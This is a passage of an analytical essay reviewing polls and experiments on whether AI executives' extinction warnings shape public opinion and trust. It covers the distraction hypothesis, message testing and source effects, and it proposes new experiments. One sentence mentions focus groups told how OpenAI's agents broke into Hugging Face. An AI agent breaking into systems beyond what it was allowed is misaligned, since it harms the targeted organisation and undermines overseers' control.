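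People had many other reasons to view AI negatively. The Blaze Media column that reported the NBC survey attributes these views to science fiction, the threat to white-collar jobs, the volume of low-quality AI content and long-standing suspicion of big companies, along with the warnings from AI's own builders. Data centres had also become unpopular with people living near them. In Gallup's poll, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. Some of the loudest warnings about jobs have come from the same executives who warn about extinction.

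A trend can't separate these causes, because they all grew together and every American was exposed to most of them. To isolate the effect of the warnings, we would need to poll a public that had heard AI's makers talk only about its benefits, and no such public exists. The influence could even run the other way, with leaders warning more often when they see that the public is already worried. But the polls do limit how much the warnings might plausibly explain. Extinction ranks near the bottom of people's complaints about AI, whereas we would expect it near the top if the warnings were the main cause of AI's bad reputation.

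Meta is another problem for the theory. Its leaders mostly play down extinction, yet Zuckerberg's net score in the Veleonis survey was twice as negative as Amodei's. Huang and Ng could still be right if warnings from one company hurt them all, but the result suggests that keeping quiet about extinction wouldn't have been enough to make an AI company popular.

### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American, but the limited British evidence looks similar. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* was published in the same week as several of the American polls. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies.

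The 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data about the field, included an Ipsos survey in which 83% of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Online samples in China tend to overrepresent educated people in cities, but that can't account for all of the 44-point gap. The Chinese public hears less from Altman and Amodei than the American public does, which fits the theory that their warnings do harm. But China also has a different government, press and recent experience of economic growth, so the gap has even more possible explanations than the American trend does.

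## Experiments on how warnings change minds

Experiments that show the warnings to randomly chosen people can isolate their effect, which polls can't do. Researchers have used such experiments to test whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms. They have done much less to test whether it matters who issues the warnings.

### Two versions of the distraction argument

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the 2023 *Nature* editorial, quotes its verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the reasoning behind this kind of complaint as two premises and a conclusion. Slightly shortened, it runs:

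1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

So talk of extinction distracts from those harms.

This argument is about institutions. Investors, executives and politicians could do everything the first premise describes without the public worrying any less about biased software. But people often have a simpler claim in mind, that someone who has just read about the end of the world will care less about an unfair loan decision.

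Evidence about how warnings affect worry may not show how they affect the use of time and money, which are limited in a way that worry isn't. A person can become more worried about everything at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on hiring software.

### What extinction headlines did to readers

The best test of the claim about individuals is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

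Participants in three of the groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics in the same tone.

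Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three measures in Study 3.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
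|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
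| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, the usual 5% threshold would still produce three or four false positives on average, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards.

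The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect is small, but people saw only five headlines. If the headlines had also distracted people from AI's present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Instead, six of the seven estimates were increases, including the only one that was clearly statistically significant.

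The exception is the impact of present harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.051). That result still deserves consideration, but Study 3 had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of just one, and its estimate was slightly positive. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

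People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps a scale that stops at 10 can't capture the difference, or perhaps people weren't taking the scenario literally.

Ratings also let people give everything a high score, so they can't measure what someone would give up to deal with something else. Participants answered soon after reading, and a few headlines may not have the same effect as years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce attention to present problems, which seems about right.

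*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), an experiment on another subject, supports the same conclusion. Some of its 2,142 American participants read a text about how much electricity AI uses. These readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on the environment, and also about its effect on humanity in general, the latter by about 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Bad news about one aspect of AI seems to increase concern about other aspects more than it draws concern away from them.

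### Money and lawmakers' time

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't settle the claim about institutions, because the participants weren't awarding grants or scheduling hearings. The evidence on that claim is mostly examples.

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that the rush of development then made more people worry about extinction.

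They also doubt that politicians have neglected AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it did not address the dangers of smaller ones. They cite an earlier analysis which found that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it were still getting funded.

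These examples count against the strongest form of the claim, that concern about extinction has pushed present harms off the agenda. They can't show what would have happened without that concern. California's legislature still spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so critics may suspect that the examples are selective. The paper concedes there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that useless.

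Extinction warnings do take up politicians' time. The day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Axios reported that Representative Ted Lieu was renewing a push for an AI "kill switch" and that Senator Bernie Sanders was convening senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Sanders had already proposed both a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres, so he can evidently attend to more than one concern. Critics on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 were still frustrated by one of his earlier events, where he mentioned data centres and labour but, they said, spent most of the time on doom.

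According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although the committee would not rule out a catastrophe.

To test whether attention to extinction takes time away from present harms, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and grants on present harms before and after the major warnings. They would also need a comparison group, such as committees or countries where the warnings got less attention. A simple count could mislead, because a frightening warning might lead a legislature to hold more hearings on all kinds of AI issues. In 2026, California's legislature passed bills on AI auditors and on children's use of companion chatbots in the same session, which fits that possibility.

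### The least compelling of six themes

Some advocates of stricter AI rules now think extinction is the wrong subject to campaign on. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the pause letter and the CAIS statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when many news stories covered suicides linked to chatbots.

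A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the average scores should be fairly stable.

Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality, mental health and existential risk were more often among the least persuasive themes, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract describes it as the weakest theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the results, because existential risk ranked last or second-last for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18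 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why extinction does badly:

- People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years, but someone who imagines the same amount being added every four months would expect it to grow only tenfold.
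- People engage more easily with things that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through a takeover by AI.

All three explanations are plausible, but the test showed only that extinction lost and wasn't designed to find out why. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but did better. In focus groups, people repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots, so death doesn't always put people off. The third explanation fits these results best. A fourth, simpler explanation is that many people think extinction from AI is unlikely and so find it less compelling than losing their job.

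The results also depend on the particular messages. One of the three mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. Three other messages about extinction might have done better or worse. In a forced choice, some message must also come last, even if people find every message alarming.

The researchers wanted to know what would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician, but they asked which message was most compelling. The most compelling message may not be the one most likely to make people act. Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

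This test is consistent with the headline experiments. Reading about extinction makes people somewhat more worried about it, but when they have to choose, they still choose jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act. Their finding that this message is poor at persuading others is more credible because it had persuaded them.

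Some researchers recommend building support for AI regulation on everyday concerns, hoping the regulation will also reduce the extreme risks. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to this kind of research. Its writer respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but not organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. The objection has some force if campaigners stress a harm they don't worry about themselves. But someone who worries about both jobs and extinction, and talks about jobs because people listen, isn't being dishonest.

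### An audience that was already worried

A longer and more personal warning might persuade people more than a headline does. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

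Among the 89 people whose survey answers from before and after could be matched, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

The starting estimate was already about three times the 2023 mean among AI researchers, probably because these people had chosen to attend, and partly because the question included the assumption that companies would go largely unimpeded. Agreement about the global priority also started far above the roughly 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates.

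People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The talk may have persuaded newcomers, but only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that experts found its arguments flawed. Experts might also have changed their estimates less because they had already heard most of it.

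The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered before the event but not after it, and if they were less persuaded than the rest, the result exaggerates the talk's effect. The answer options were also so coarse that moving up one option in the middle of the scale counted as 20 percentage points, so a mean rise of 6 points required only about a third of the audience to move. The talk probably persuaded some people, at least for the evening, but there is no way to know how many would have changed their answers after an hour on another subject.

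Other small studies have the same weakness or a different one. Wilson reported a pilot on the Effective Altruism Forum in which 79% of people said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes of reading. But asking people whether a worrying text has made them more worried tends to encourage them to say yes. *Paper Summary* describes a study in the United States and the Netherlands in which mass media items raised awareness of extinction risk, with a larger effect among women and graduates.

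Counterarguments may make a large difference. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary, about 570 people read arguments for AI risk. Without counterarguments, their average estimate of the risk rose by only 1.3%. When they also saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. If the summary is accurate, either written arguments have a much smaller effect than the Harvard event appeared to have, or the event's effect was smaller than it appeared.

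### Whether the speaker matters

The critics of company leaders assume that an extinction warning from Sam Altman affects people differently from the same warning by a professor. No published experiment appears to have tested this by randomly varying whether a company leader or somebody else gives the warning, though several studies come fairly close.

Field gave AI experts one of four texts at random: Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but opinions hardly changed after any of them. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the study could reliably detect only a very large effect. Each text also had a different writer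 and a different argument, so even a clear result couldn't have shown which of the two was responsible.

In the first of two rounds of focus groups, Engagious found that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei convinced liberals but not conservatives. For the second round, in August 2026, the firm replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard about. The new version was much more persuasive and made the danger sound real rather than speculative.

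This may be the most useful finding for anyone who wants to be believed, because it suggests that describing an incident persuades people better than citing an authority. But the firm changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, and it didn't assign people to the versions at random. The participants may also have disliked these three men in particular. Support for the specific safety rules the firm proposed didn't depend on any of this. Participants in the first round already supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

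Brodeur and colleagues did vary the source at random. Their participants read good or bad news about AI and the environment, which the text credited either to scientists or to a news article. The table shows how far each version moved beliefs about AI's environmental impact, on the scale from −100 to 100:

| Source | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | +20.4 | −28.4 |
| News article | +20.7 | −30.4 |

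The content of the message mattered a great deal, but its source hardly mattered. The source made a significant difference to only one of many outcomes, people's preference for a fridge with AI, and with that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

The speaker may still matter in other cases. The two versions differed in little more than phrases such as "a recent scientific study" and "a recent news article". Neither named a person, and the journalists were reporting what scientists had found. Readers had no particular reason to suspect either source of trying to sell them something, whereas many people suspect Altman of this. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that later research should look at trust in particular institutions, such as technology companies and governments.

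Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the closest design so far. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each viewed a mock social media post about a risk from AI for 40 seconds. The post was randomly attributed to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, science influencers or an AI. Participants rated their trust in AI before and after. The data are public, so others can check how much the source mattered. But the experiment measured trust in AI and in science, not in the companies, and "AI companies" is a vaguer source than a well-known chief executive. Only about 106 people saw each source's post.

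### Whether candour costs a company trust

Experiments on individual products suggest that being candid about risks can reduce trust somewhat. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read about the risks of using language models for health information trusted the models less than people who didn't (2.73 versus 3.13 on a five-point scale). In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people chatted with an AI system, and some saw a banner warning that it tended to flatter users. The explicit warnings lowered trust slightly but had little effect on how much the system's advice influenced people.

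A warning about a chatbot's mistakes is only loosely comparable to a warning about extinction. Telling people that a product gives bad health advice makes it sound worse, but telling them that its successors could overpower humanity might make the product sound impressive. Both studies also measured trust in the AI, and someone could trust a product less while trusting its maker more for being honest about it.

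Companies also make promises to win trust. Wang and colleagues note that increasing public trust was one of three stated goals of the White House commitments, though most of the commitments gave the public no way to check whether companies had kept them. No experiment seems to have shown people an AI developer's safety pledge and then measured their trust in the developer, so nobody knows whether such pledges increase trust.

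### An experiment that would answer the question

The obvious difficulty in varying the speaker is that researchers shouldn't put words into real people's mouths. The CAIS statement solves this problem, because Altman and Hinton both signed the same sentence, as did other company leaders, academics and some politicians. A researcher could truthfully attribute it to any of them. The experiment could assign people at random to seven groups:

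1. The statement, with Altman named as a signatory and described as the head of OpenAI.
2. The statement, with a university academic named instead.
3. The statement, with a former employee of an AI company named, if one signed it.
4. The statement, with a politician named.
5. The statement with no name.
6. A real passage in which Altman describes only AI's benefits.
7. A text about something unrelated to AI.

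All participants would say in their own words what worries them about AI before any question mentioned extinction. They would then estimate the probability of extinction, say whether they thought the speaker was sincere, and rate their trust in OpenAI. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any effect had lasted.

If Altman's name raised people's estimates less than the academic's did, this would show that listeners discount a warning from someone with a stake. The sixth group is there to test whether candour reduces trust in OpenAI, by comparing people who read Altman's warning with people who read about the benefits. The experiment would also bear on a claim by David Sacks, the former White House adviser, who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative consumer sentiment about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If he is right, the groups that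 read a warning should view AI more negatively than the group that read about something else.

Such an experiment would be feasible. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. Seven groups of that size would total 2,758 people. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, or about 11,000, which is close to the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

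A companion experiment could do the same for promises, using companies' real records. One group would read only that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. A second group would also read that it dropped the unconditional promise in 2026, and a third would instead read that it delayed a training run later that year. A control group would read none of this. Comparing the groups' trust in Anthropic would show whether a promise earns trust by itself and how much trust a company loses by going back on it.
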